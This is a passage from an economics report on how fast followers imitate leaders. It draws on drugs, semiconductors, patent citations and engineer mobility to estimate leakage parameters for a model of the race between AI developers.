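The gap between social and private returns is most useful for setting the leader's reward. In the case studies, the innovator keeps about half of the total gain, so its imitators together can receive at most the other half. This limit is loose because customers take much of that half and the innovator's share depends heavily on the method. In the 2019 estimates, the private return is about a quarter of the social return. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*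 (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. He used productivity and profits in the whole business sector and counted benefits long after the innovator's profits had faded, whereas Mansfield stopped counting in 1973 for most innovations.

None of these shares limits how much a follower can learn.

The gap between social and private returns tends to be larger where imitation is cheap, so comparisons between industries might help to show whether leakage in AI is likely to be high or low. So far these comparisons are too coarse to help much. Lucking and colleagues found that productivity spillovers were about 35 percent larger in manufacturing than elsewhere, but the difference was only weakly significant, and they found almost no other differences between the two groups.

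The gap between social and private returns doesn't show how long imitation takes. The social return in the United States was about 64 percent in 1985 and 61 percent in 2015, but this similarity doesn't show that followers took as long to catch up in 2015 as in 1985. The statistical model relates a firm's output to its neighbours' research up to the previous year, and the researchers chose that one-year delay rather than measuring it.

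Nordhaus's estimate includes an assumption about speed, that an innovator's extra profits fade by about 20 percent a year, or 1.8 percent a month. The 20 percent was a judgment, and it reflects more than diffusion, because profits also fade when a newer product replaces the old one.

The 0.231 also cannot be used as the diffusion rate, δ, because it is a ratio of two percentage changes and has no unit of time. If a modeller treated it as a monthly rate, leakage alone would halve the follower's gap to a stationary leader in under three months, compared with more than two and a half years for a yearly rate. The data give no reason to prefer either reading.

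## Drugs and semiconductors as comparison cases

Drugs and semiconductors can help explain why copying is cheap in one industry and nearly impossible in another, which averages across dozens of industries cannot. Drug companies' development records show when each company began testing its product, so researchers can check whether a follower started before or after the leader finished. In semiconductors, followers have often known what the leader made and still needed years to make it themselves.

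### Three ways to imitate a drug

A generic is a copy of a small-molecule drug, a chemical compound that is fairly easy to synthesise. A biosimilar is a near-copy of a biologic, a much larger molecule that living cells produce. A follow-on drug is a new compound that resembles the first drug in its class or works in the same way. For example, the ulcer drug Zantac was a follow-on to Tagamet.

*Cost of Generic Drug Development and Approval* (Sertkaya, Lord and Berger, 2021) estimates the cost and duration of each stage of developing a generic drug. For a simple unpatented pill that needs no tests on people, the company works out how to make the active ingredient, develops a formulation, checks it in the laboratory and produces trial batches. This takes 30.5 months and costs about $2 million. Preparing the application and getting it approved by the US Food and Drug Administration takes another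 28.4 months but costs only about $0.4 million. Nearly half of the delay therefore comes after the company has learned how to make the drug.

About 53 percent of these generic drug projects reach the market. Including the cost of failures and of tying up money for almost five years, Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the expected cost of one successful generic at $5.3 million in their worked table, but $6.5 million in their text for the same example. *Prescription Drugs*, a US government report to Congress, cites published estimates of $1.2 billion to $2.6 billion for a new drug. The ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost is therefore about 0.002 to 0.005, less than a hundredth of Mansfield's average of 0.65. Part of the difference is that Mansfield also counted plant and marketing costs.

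Reverse engineering explains only some of the saving. Much of the cost of a new drug comes from testing whether it is safe and works. Before 1984, an American company that wanted to sell a copy generally had to repeat the animal studies and clinical trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let it rely on the original company's results and show only that its copy acts in the same way in the body. The law thus gave imitators free use of the industry's most valuable knowledge, without any improvement in their ability to copy drugs.

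The cost rises quickly as the product gets harder to characterise. Sertkaya and colleagues assume that testing a copy of a simple pill against the original takes 50 healthy volunteers at $2,000 each, or $100,000. For glatiramoids, complex mixtures used to treat multiple sclerosis, they assume a trial of 450 patients at $54,000 each, or $24.3 million, with a 50% chance of success.

Biosimilars take even more money and time to develop. *Accelerating biosimilar market access* puts the typical cost at more than $150 million and the time at more than eight years, and *Biosimilars Targeting Pathogens* gives $100 million to $200 million and eight to ten years. The imitator has to develop its own manufacturing process, buy the original drug at list price for comparison, and run clinical trials.

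Regulators are now reducing the last of these costs. In October 2025, the FDA proposed dropping many of the trials that compare a biosimilar's effectiveness with the original's, which take one to three years and cost $24 million on average. In March 2026, it proposed simplifying studies of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. This would save up to about $20 million per product, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026). A $150 million project that saved both amounts would still cost $106 million, about 20 times as much as a simple generic. The cost gap between biosimilars and generics helps explain why the FDA has approved only 76 biosimilars, compared with more than 30,000 generics.

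Imitators save the least money on follow-on drugs, because each one is a new molecule that needs its own trials. Its total research cost can match or exceed that of the first drug in the class.

| Type of imitation | Imitator's cost | Cost ratio | Time ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple generic | $5–7 million | 0.002–0.005 | 0.3–0.5 | About 11–12 years, the average effective patent life |
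| Biosimilar | $100–200 million | 0.04–0.17 | 0.5–1.0 | 22 years on average for seven older biologics |
| Follow-on drug | Similar to the original | About 1 | About 1 | 1.2 years (median, late 1990s) |

The ratios are rough because they compare typical imitators with typical new drugs, rather than each copy with its original. The time ratios assume that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval.

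Generic makers use nearly everything the leader learned and arrive a decade late, while makers of follow-on drugs save little or nothing and arrive within about a year. This is almost the reverse of the order a modeller might expect, and legal barriers explain much of it. *Biologic Drug Prices in Medicare Part B After Entry of Biosimilars* is the source of the 22-year average, and its longest lag is 29.5 years, for the anaemia drug epoetin. Congress created the approval route for biosimilars only in 2010, and the FDA approved the first one in 2015. Epoetin had been on sale since 1989, so no American biosimilar could have followed it in less than about 26 years, however quickly a rival learned to make it.

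### Races that look like copying

Critics call follow-on drugs "me-too" drugs, assuming that companies wait for a breakthrough and then imitate it. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, tested this assumption on 72 drug classes whose first drug won American approval between 1960 and 1998, and on the 235 follow-on drugs that joined them by 2003. The median time from the first approval to the second fell from 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that began in 1995–98. If this interval were an imitation lag, the fall would mean that copying had become more than eight times faster.

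The development records suggest a different explanation. The table shows how far along the follow-on drugs were in development when the first drug in their class won approval. Phase III trials are large, late-stage trials.

| First drug approved | Follow-ons that already existed as compounds | Already tested in humans | Already in Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent |
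| 1970s | 45 percent | 27 percent | 13 percent |
| 1980–84 | 85 percent | 50 percent | 11 percent |
| 1985–89 | 100 percent | 67 percent | 39 percent |
| 1990–94 | 100 percent | 92 percent | 45 percent |
| 1995–98 | 100 percent | 96 percent | 67 percent |

By the 1990s, nearly every follow-on drug had entered human trials before there was an approved product to copy. The painkiller Vioxx was approved 140 days after Celebrex, the first drug in its class, which is too little time to develop a drug. In a substantial number of recent classes, the first drug to reach the market was not the first to enter trials. DiMasi and Paquette conclude that the companies were racing each other, and that the drug that reached the market first came to be called the breakthrough.

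The last rows of the table probably exaggerate the change. A company that started work only after a 1997 approval would normally have needed until at least 2007 to get its own drug approved, well after the 2003 cut-off. DiMasi and Paquette think such late arrivals would make little difference, since a crowded class offers a newcomer little reward. The rise also appears in classes that began in 1985–89, where the cut-off matters less. Even though slow imitators had at least 14 years to join these classes, two thirds of the follow-on drugs had entered human trials before the first approval, compared with about a quarter in the 1970s.

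DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D*, added patent filings to the evidence and again found that drug development looked more like a race than imitation. The same research centre, at Tufts University, later examined 40 drug classes. In classes that began in 2005–11, 90 percent of the later drugs had entered human trials, or their developers had applied to start them, before the first drug in the class was approved, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (2015). Drug companies help to fund the centre, and the industry's trade association part-funded the 2011 paper. Both have an interest in showing that follow-on drugs are not copies, though the approval dates are public.

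These studies rule out copying of the approved product but not earlier leakage. A company that read the leader's first patent eight years before approval, and then began work on a similar molecule, would appear in the table as a parallel developer. DiMasi and Paquette suggest that advances in basic biology and closer ties to scientific networks led several firms to the same idea at about the same time. Approval dates cannot show whether the idea came from university research, which would be a shared source, or from one firm's conference talk, which would be leakage.

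The method would still be very useful for AI. If the lag is shorter than the follower's development time, the follower started before the leader finished, so even a rough start date is informative. But AI developers do not have to register training runs in advance, and outsiders rarely learn when a project started.

Other industries may have the same problem. DiMasi and Paquette cite work by the economists Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort on 46 innovations, for which the average time until a competitor entered fell from about 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to just under 3.5 years in 1967–86. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall partly to more mobile skilled workers and faster diffusion of technical knowledge, which would increase leakage, and partly to larger markets and more potential entrants, which would produce more parallel projects.

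### Early lags in semiconductors

American firms made most of the early advances in semiconductors. In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton compared when firms in different countries first produced the major devices of the 1950s and 1960s. European and Japanese firms were typically about two to three years behind the Americans.

Some of the knowledge that closed this gap was transferred deliberately rather than leaked. In the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese firms licensed a great deal of technology from American companies that could not invest directly in Japan. Later, the government-owned telephone company NTT passed designs and production methods for memory chips to other Japanese firms at little cost.

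It was also hard to say who was following whom. For 20 innovations, Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, recorded the month in which each firm began to sell the new device in Britain. Which firm had been first was sometimes controversial, because several had developed the same device in parallel.

### Learning to make memory chips

An engineer can slice open a rival's chip and photograph every layer, but the photographs don't show the temperatures, timings, gas mixtures and cleaning routines needed to mass-produce it. Chipmakers measure success in production by yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a product's life, up to 90 percent of the output may be defective, and with experience this can fall below 10 percent. If the factory's running costs stay the same, raising yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of each working chip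 to a ninth.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 to measure how much production experience passes between firms. Production costs fell by about 20 percent each time a firm's experience doubled. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one more.

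A small producer learns mainly from other firms, even if a rival's chip adds only a third as much to its experience as one of its own. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, of which the leader made 40 million and a follower 10 million. The leader's effective experience is then 40 + 60/3 = 60 million chips, and the follower's is 10 + 90/3 = 40 million, three quarters of it from other firms. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of experience, the follower's costs are about 14 percent higher than the leader's. If firms learned nothing from each other, the leader would have four times as much experience as the follower, and the follower's costs would be 56 percent higher.

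Irwin and Klenow also found that experience passed between countries as easily as within them, and that Japanese firms learned no faster than others. These findings weaken the common explanation that Japan caught up because its firms shared knowledge with each other and kept it from foreigners. Little experience carried over from one generation of chips to the next, so a follower could start each generation with nearly as much useful experience as the leader, even after doing badly in the previous one.

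The factor of one third is the closest thing in the older literature to a leakage parameter, because it compares a firm's own experience directly with that of its rivals. But like the 0.231 for knowledge spillovers, it has no unit of time, so it cannot serve as δ. It also describes improvements in making a product that firms already know how to make. The estimate of how fast firms learn depends on the method as well. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of memory chips, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once.

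*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes rising yields to deliberate engineering work, and finds that a firm loses some of the resulting knowledge even when it moves a new process to another of its own sites. IBM had more success. Its engineers reported in 1982 that they had compared yields at plants in Germany and Vermont in minute detail, and that yields rose at both. But rivals do not get the help that IBM's plants gave each other, and Tilton thought that another factory could use much of this learning only with technical assistance from the firm that had it.

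### China's chipmakers and the equipment limit

Chinese firms are several years behind in making the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading manufacturer, began mass production of its 7-nanometre generation in 2018. China's SMIC first made simple chips of that class for bitcoin mining, and by August 2023 it was making the main processor of a Huawei phone, a lag of about five years. A newer Huawei processor that SMIC made in late 2025 was still less dense than the 5-nanometre chips TSMC had produced since 2020. By then TSMC was starting to make 2-nanometre chips. The lag at the beginning of 2026 was therefore more than five years, with little sign that it was shrinking.

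The gap is smaller in memory. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of working memory for computers, began selling DDR5 chips around the end of 2024, about four years after South Korea's SK Hynix introduced them. YMTC, which makes flash storage, released chips with more than 200 layers in 2022, within months of the leading firms. These are all dates of first sale, and a company can sell a new chip long before its yield is high enough to make money.

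Equipment accounts for much of the difference between logic and flash. TSMC prints the finest patterns on its logic chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship any to China. Flash makers can do without EUV because they increase capacity by stacking more layers. To make fine patterns on logic chips without EUV, SMIC has to print each one in several passes on older machines, and every extra step can ruin the chip. If 30 extra steps each succeed 99 percent of the time, they spoil about 26 percent of the chips that would otherwise have worked.

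China is also trying to build EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. The engineers brought knowledge from ASML, but the team still expected to need several more years, partly because an EUV machine contains lenses and other parts that few suppliers in the world can make.

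### Which cases resemble AI

Four features do most to explain the differences between these cases, and they also show where each one is a poor guide to AI.

| Case | What the finished product reveals | Scarce equipment | Legal barriers | Valuable life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug | Nearly the whole recipe | No | Strong until the patents expire | Over a decade |
| Biosimilar | The molecule, but not how to grow it | Specialised plant | Patents and costly proof of similarity | Often over two decades |
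| Follow-on drug | That the approach works | No | Full clinical trials | About a decade |
| Advanced chip | The design, but not the process | Yes | Export controls | A few years |
| Closed AI model | Its behavior | Yes, AI chips | Contracts, secrecy law and export controls | Months at the frontier |
| Open-weight AI model | Its parameters, but not its training | Only to run or retrain it | Licence terms | Months at the frontier |

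An open-weight model is even easier to copy than a pill, because a download is exact and needs no factory. A closed model is more like a biologic, because an imitator can buy samples and compare them with its own product but has to develop its own process. The AI imitator has one large advantage over the biosimilar maker, since its model only has to be about as useful as the leader's and need not resemble it otherwise.

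AI developers also need scarce equipment, but they mainly need it in quantity. A developer with older AI chips can use more of them or train for longer, at a higher cost, while a chipmaker without EUV machines has fewer ways around the problem. A race model should therefore treat China's five-year lag in logic chips as a limit on the follower's computing power, not as the lag of Chinese AI models. This limit reduces both the follower's own research and its ability to use what it learns from the leader.

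Legal barriers make the lags for drugs nearly useless for AI. A rival could make a simple pill in two and a half years and have it approved in five, but patents usually keep it off the market for more than a decade. No regulator requires an AI developer to prove that its model is equivalent to a competitor's. The cost figures are a little more useful. A follower that steals a finished model or downloads an open one skips almost as much of the leader's work as a generic maker does, so a cost ratio below 0.01 is plausible. That ratio would be far too low for a follower that has to train its own model.

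How long a product stays valuable affects which followers we observe. A generic drug that arrives after 12 years can still sell. If a frontier AI model stays competitive for a year, a copy that takes five months gets seven months of sales, and a copy that takes two years gets none. Companies that expect to be that slow will either not try or start before the leader has finished. The followers that appear shortly after a new AI model will therefore include many that were already working on something similar, even if leakage is high.

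In that respect, follow-on drugs are the closest match for competition between leading AI laboratories. The companies work on similar ideas, watch each other's results, and spend similar amounts. The main difference is that an AI laboratory can change direction much faster. A drug company that learns something useful from a rival's trial may be years into testing a molecule it can't alter, while an AI laboratory can use the same kind of information in its next training run.

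## Patent and paper citations as traces of knowledge flow, from 1993

Citations leave a trace of what a follower learned from a leader. Drug development records can show that the follower started before the leader finished, but not what the follower had already learned from the leader. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and scientific papers cite earlier papers, so researchers can measure how often and how soon later inventors cite a piece of work, and where those inventors are.

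Patent citations also serve a legal purpose by marking off earlier inventions that the new patent does not cover. Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, explain that American applicants must disclose any earlier inventions they know of, and that omitting an important one can invalidate the patent. But each citation may narrow what the applicant can claim. The patent examiner decides the final list of citations and can add patents the inventor had never seen. Caballero and Jaffe therefore assume only that citations are proportional to the ideas inventors used, and they let the proportion change from year to year. The average patent in their sample made about 5 citations in 1975 and 7.6 in 1992. They attribute the increase mainly to changes in patent office practice, such as computer searches, rather than to inventors borrowing more.

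### Do citations come from nearby?

In 1993, Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used citations to test whether knowledge spreads more easily over short distances. This is hard to test because industries cluster. Silicon Valley has so many chip firms that they would often cite one another even if they never communicated.

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) started with patents that American universities and companies had applied for in 1975 and 1980, and found the later patents that cited them. They excluded citations by the original patent's owner, since these don't show knowledge reaching another organization. They matched each remaining citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original. If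 citations reflected only where the industry was located, the two groups should come from that place equally often.

About 7 percent of the patents citing the 1980 university patents came from the same metropolitan area as the patent they cited, compared with about 1 percent of the controls. The figures were roughly 10 and 4 percent for the same state, and 69 and 59 percent for the same country. A patent citing a 1980 company patent was two to three times as likely as its control to come from the same metropolitan area.

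Anyone can read a patent from anywhere, so the extra nearby citations suggest that some of the knowledge spread through personal contact. But even for the university patents, the effect was about six extra local citations per hundred, and 93 of the hundred came from elsewhere.

Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the technology classes used to select controls were too broad. If a class covers both lasers and memory chips, a citing patent on lasers may be matched with a control patent on memory chips, whose makers are in a different part of the country. The citing patent would then look unusually local even if no knowledge had passed between neighbours. When Thompson and Fox-Kean chose controls from much narrower subclasses, the evidence for localization within the United States largely disappeared, although the effect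 of national borders remained.

Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1998), in *International Knowledge Flows*, found that patents in the same class were about 100 times as likely to cite each other as patents in different classes, while inventors in the same country were typically only 30 to 80 percent more likely to cite each other than inventors in different countries. Because technology affects citation so much more than geography does, a small error in matching control patents by technology can produce a large false effect of geography.

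Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) published a reply in the same issue of the journal. Narrow matching also has drawbacks. Many citing patents have no close match and drop out of the comparison, and those that remain may be unusual. The inventors of a control patent from the same narrow specialty and city may also have learned from the original patent without citing it, in which case the comparison would miss some of the leakage it is meant to detect. Narrow matching may therefore understate localization, though matching on broad classes probably overstates it.

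### Citations that examiners add

Alcácer and Gittelman reported in 2006 that examiners had added 63 percent of the citations on the average American patent. This seems to be a serious problem, because a citation the inventor never saw cannot show that the inventor learned anything.

Thompson (2006), in another paper called *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, compared inventors' and examiners' citations on the same patent, which removes the need to find a control. Examiners look for relevant earlier patents wherever they come from, so their citations show roughly where the relevant technology is. At the average citation lag, inventors' citations were 20 percent more likely than examiners' to match the citing patent's country, so if half of the examiners' citations were domestic, about 60 percent of the inventors' would be. American inventors' citations were 25 percent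 more likely than examiners' to match the citing patent's state or metropolitan area.

This is good evidence that inventors know more about nearby work, but it does not prove that they used all of it. The effect within countries faded as the cited patents got older, but national borders remained a barrier.

Later studies disagree about whether citations have become more or less localized over time. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (2019) repeated the matched comparison for patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, following each group for ten years and choosing controls in several ways. It found that localization had grown since the 1980s, both within the United States and between countries. *Is distance dying at last?* (Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen, 2011) found that the advantage of being in the same country had shrunk over time, but by less in pharmaceuticals and in information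 and communication technology.

These findings can both be true because the 2019 study measures where citations come from, while Griffith and colleagues measure how soon they arrive. Foreign inventors may hear of an invention sooner than they used to but still build on it less often than domestic inventors do. The speed result matters more for a race model. The home advantage shrank less in information technology, the sector closest to AI, so foreign AI developers may still learn of an advance somewhat later than domestic ones.

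### How the chance of citation rises and falls

A new patent gets few citations at first because few inventors know about it. Citations then increase as knowledge of it spreads, and eventually decline as newer inventions replace it. Caballero and Jaffe describe this with a citation function. In its simplest version, the chance that a patent cites another one granted L years earlier is

citation frequency = α × e^(−βL) × (1 − e^(−γL))

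The diffusion rate, γ, determines how quickly inventors come across an idea, and the last bracket is the probability that an inventor has seen it after L years. The obsolescence rate, β, determines how quickly the idea loses its usefulness, and α sets the overall level of citation.

They estimated the function from a random 1% sample of US patents granted from 1975 to 1992, with about 82,000 citations. The simplest version gave γ = 0.816 and β = 0.074 per year. The table shows what these rates imply, with α set to 1.

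| Years since the earlier patent | Chance that an inventor has seen it | Usefulness remaining | Relative citation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 percent | 93 percent | 0.52 |
| 2 | 80 percent | 86 percent | 0.69 |
| 3 | 91 percent | 80 percent | 0.73 |
| 5 | 98 percent | 69 percent | 0.68 |
| 10 | Nearly 100 percent | 48 percent | 0.48 |

The most frequent lag is the one at which the function peaks:

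most frequent lag = ln(1 + γ/β) / γ = ln(1 + 0.816/0.074) / 0.816 = 3.0 years

The average time for an idea to reach an inventor is much shorter, 1/γ, which is about 1.2 years, or about 1.4 years in other versions of the model. Caballero and Jaffe note that this agrees with Mansfield's survey, in which information leaked out within 12 to 18 months. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the function assumes that inventors can use an idea as soon as they see it. If they need another year of research first, they must learn of it sooner than the estimate implies.

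In the preferred version of the model, knowledge becomes obsolete as new inventions accumulate rather than as years pass, which fits the data much better. Diffusion still depends on calendar time. If a field produced inventions ten times as fast, the obsolescence rate β would therefore rise from 0.074 to 0.74 a year, and the most common citation lag would fall from 3.0 years to 11 months, even though the diffusion rate γ stayed the same.

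Followers in the faster field would be less well informed. Under this model, a typical inventor has seen a share γ/(γ + β) of the knowledge that is still useful, and that share would fall from 92 to 52 percent. A race model in which followers learn of each advance after a fixed delay would produce the same effect, because a faster leader makes more advances during the delay.

### Fields and countries

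Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Flows of Knowledge from Universities and Federal Labs*, applied a similar function to more than 600,000 patents. They estimated an obsolescence rate of about 0.2 a year and a most frequent lag of about five years. Their estimate of the diffusion rate was about 0.000004 a year, which would mean that an idea took some 250,000 years to reach the average inventor. This estimate is so small because they fixed the baseline value of α at 1, so the diffusion rate also reflects how rarely one patent cites another. The most frequent lag in their model is 1 divided by the obsolescence rate, so it provides no separate evidence of how fast inventors learn.

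The estimates imply that citations peak after about 3.9 years for patents in electronics, optics and nuclear technology, and after 5.4 years for those in drugs and medicine. The shorter lag does not show that electronics firms were better at learning from each other, because electronics knowledge became obsolete sooner. One year after grant, an electronics patent was 89 percent more likely to attract a citation than a patent in the miscellaneous baseline group, but after 20 years it was 36 percent less likely.

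Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. A follower can apparently learn quickly from a few sources and still look slow because it doesn't cite many. Inventors in Japan were less than half as likely as those in the United States to cite American patents, and the gap did not close with time as it did for European and Canadian inventors. But Jaffe and Trajtenberg later found that Japanese citations typically came sooner than those of other countries, and Mansfield had found that Japanese firms saved a lot of time and money by using outside technology.

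### Why papers and patents lag behind information

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan, 2006) used citations between scientific papers as well as between patents. When one company's scientists cited another company's papers, the most frequent lag was 3.3 years. For patents involving the same companies, it was 4.8 years. Citations between universities lagged by about three years.

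These lags are two to four times as long as the 12 to 18 months in the survey evidence, mainly because a manager can know what a rival is doing long before anyone in the firm publishes something based on it. The firm's researchers have to do their own work, write it up, and wait for a journal or the patent office. Even without these delays, the most common lag would be longer than the average learning time. In the example above, inventors took 1.2 years on average to see an idea, but the peak came at 3.0 years because until then ideas were spreading faster than they were going out of date.

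The 1.5-year difference between the paper and patent lags may mean that scientists share results more readily, since publishing first earns them credit, or that follow-up inventions take longer than follow-up papers. Neither lag measures how long imitation takes, because most of the citing researchers were working on something new, and a firm that wanted only to copy could have finished earlier or later.

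### The lag in AI research topics

Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, measured the lag between the two countries by comparing the keywords of their AI papers rather than the citations between them. They compared papers written entirely in China with papers written entirely in the United States, all published from 2000 to 2019. For each year of American papers, they looked for the year of Chinese papers with the most similar keywords. They measured similarity as the number of keywords in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

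The lag averaged 5.6 years for American papers from 2000 to 2009. It fell from five years for papers from 2010 to one year for those from 2015 and zero for those from 2018. Min and colleagues interpret this as rapid imitation followed by a more independent course. They credit open publication of papers and algorithms, researchers who returned from abroad, and China's own investment.

The lag of zero for 2018 is less convincing than the decline up to 2015, because the data end in 2019. They could show Chinese researchers matching the American topics of 2018 only in 2018 or 2019, so the measured lag could not have been more than one year. For the topics of 2015, the limit was four years.

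Differences in the number of papers can also appear in the measure as differences in timing. Suppose American researchers use 100 keywords in one year and Chinese researchers use only 20, all of them among the American 100. The similarity is 20/100, or 0.20. A few years later, Chinese researchers publish more and use 60 keywords, of which 50 are on the old American list. The similarity is now 50/110, or 0.45, so the measure shows a lag of several years even though Chinese researchers were working on current topics all along.

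Something like this may have happened, since the Chinese papers of 2016 were the best match for the American papers of both 2007 and 2015. Chinese-only AI papers also began to outnumber American-only ones in 2014, shortly before the measured lag almost disappeared.

Even a true lag of zero would show only that researchers in both countries were studying the same subjects at about the same time. It would not show whether one group copied the other or they worked in parallel.

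Countries can work on the same topics and get results of different quality. American papers were usually at least 1.5 times as likely as the world average to be among the most-cited fifth of AI papers, while Chinese papers rose from about half the average to just below it. In 2026, eight years after the topic lag had apparently vanished, Chinese models were still at least five months behind the best American ones. The topic lag may help show when a follower knows what to work on, but how many months it trails in capability also depends on computing power, engineering and unpublished methods.

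### What a race model can take from citations

Citations are most useful for comparing knowledge flows between groups of developers. They could help a modeller decide whether knowledge should reach domestic followers more readily than foreign ones, or nearby laboratories more readily than distant ones. If inventors are 30 to 80 percent more likely to cite someone from their own country, knowledge flows between countries at about 56 to 77 percent of the rate within them. A modeller who assumed that leakage lets domestic followers close 10 percent of the capability gap each month might then try 5.6 to 7.7 percent for foreign ones.

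That calculation assumes that less frequent citation means slower learning, which the Japanese case shows can be wrong. It also relies on decades-old patents, mostly in fields very different from AI. The range is reasonable for testing how much a border matters in the model, but not for estimating Chinese leakage.

The overall diffusion rate, δ, has to come from another source, because γ, like Mansfield's information lag, measures how quickly people hear of an advance, and hearing of it does not close a capability gap. An annual γ of 0.816 means that about 6.6 percent of the inventors who have not yet seen an idea come across it each month.

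Citations cannot be used to calculate an imitation cost ratio either, because they do not record what the follower spent or what it would have spent alone. A firm that uses a rival's patent to avoid 90 units of research adds one citation to the count, and so does a firm that finds the patent after finishing its own work and lists it on a lawyer's advice.

Direct copies are also largely missing from the data, because a patent has to cover something new. A generic drug maker that reproduces a pill exactly has no new compound to patent, so it makes no citation. Citations tend to follow inventors who change employers, but an AI laboratory that learned a rival's training method from a new recruit and kept it secret would leave no citation.

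## Staff mobility as a channel of leakage, from 1999

Engineers who change jobs can carry knowledge that appears in no patent or paper. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) looked for this effect in the semiconductor industry. They compared how often major patent holders changed employers in each region with how local the citations to that region's patents were. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, where engineers often moved between firms but seldom left the area. Job moves may therefore explain part of the excess in local citations that earlier studies had attributed to personal contact.

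Regions differ in many ways besides mobility, so researchers have to follow the people who moved to find out what knowledge a move transfers. Silicon Valley, for example, had both a dense cluster of chip firms and very high turnover. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) cites figures showing that more than 35 percent of employees at Silicon Valley electronics firms left each year in the 1970s.

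### Following engineers between firms

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, searched for inventors who had patented first in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches and kept the 28 they considered reliable. These engineers' 82 later patents made 572 citations, of which 8.4 percent went to the engineer's former employer. Among control patents of the same technology class and date, 3.5 percent belonged to that employer. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 28 extra citations, or one per engineer.

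Samsung's history suggests that one citation per hire understates how much such hires mattered. When the company entered the memory-chip business in 1983, it opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and recruited Korean engineers from firms such as IBM and Intel. Korean chipmakers sometimes paid such recruits three or four times what they paid their chief executives. The laboratory mastered the design and production process for a 64K memory chip in six months, though competitors had predicted that Samsung would need more than three years to produce one. Ten months later, the laboratory had designed its own 256K chip. Of Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989, 14 had worked overseas and another 14 had graduate degrees from American universities.

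Samsung had also paid to license the 64K design from the American company Micron and for a lot of help from equipment suppliers. Neither counts as leakage, but because both contributed, the case study can't show how much of the six months' success came from the recruits. Experienced engineers would have helped most with the know-how behind the design, which Micron was very reluctant to share.

A second paper, *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), studied when engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones brought knowledge with them. They were more likely to do so when the new employer relied less on its own past technology, when their expertise was far from what the employer already knew, and when they worked outside its core business. If this holds for AI, hiring an engineer teaches a newcomer more than it teaches a leading laboratory that already works on nearly the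 same methods.

All of these comparisons may exaggerate the effect of hiring. Firms tend to recruit people whose work they already find useful, and they would probably have cited that work more than average even without hiring them. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring firms cited their future recruits' patents unusually often before the move. They therefore measured how much a firm's citations to the recruit's earlier patents rose after the move, and subtracted the change for similar patents by inventors who had not moved.

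By this measure, hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of the inventor's earlier ideas by 202 percent. Citations rose from 0.014 to 0.040 a year for each earlier patent, so a recruit with ten patents brought the firm about one extra citation every four years. Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier patents. Colleagues who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only a third, and the recruit's share remained high for years. A follower that hires away a leader's expert may therefore lose much of the benefit if the expert later leaves. Singh and Agrawal caution that even their method does not fully establish cause and effect, because a firm may hire someone as part of a wider push into a field.

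Knowledge can also flow back to the firm that lost the employee. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their staff. A race model in which departures help only the follower would leave out this reverse flow.

### Secrets and skill

A recruit may know a specific secret, such as how the leader prepares its training data, or may be a very good researcher. Only the secret counts as leakage of the leader's advance, because skill raises the follower's own research, *a*.

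Suppose a secret immediately closes two points of a follower's gap, while a skilled recruit with no secrets raises the follower's own research from 0.5 to 0.55 points a month. The skilled recruit takes 40 months to add as much as the secret did, but keeps adding to the follower's progress after the leader halts and even after the follower has overtaken it. Most real recruits bring both secrets and skill, so a modeller who counts the whole effect of hiring as leakage will overestimate the slowdown that better security could cause.

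Patent studies measure something in between. The recruits' earlier ideas were already public, so what they added was mainly the know-how to use them.

### Closer to cause and effect

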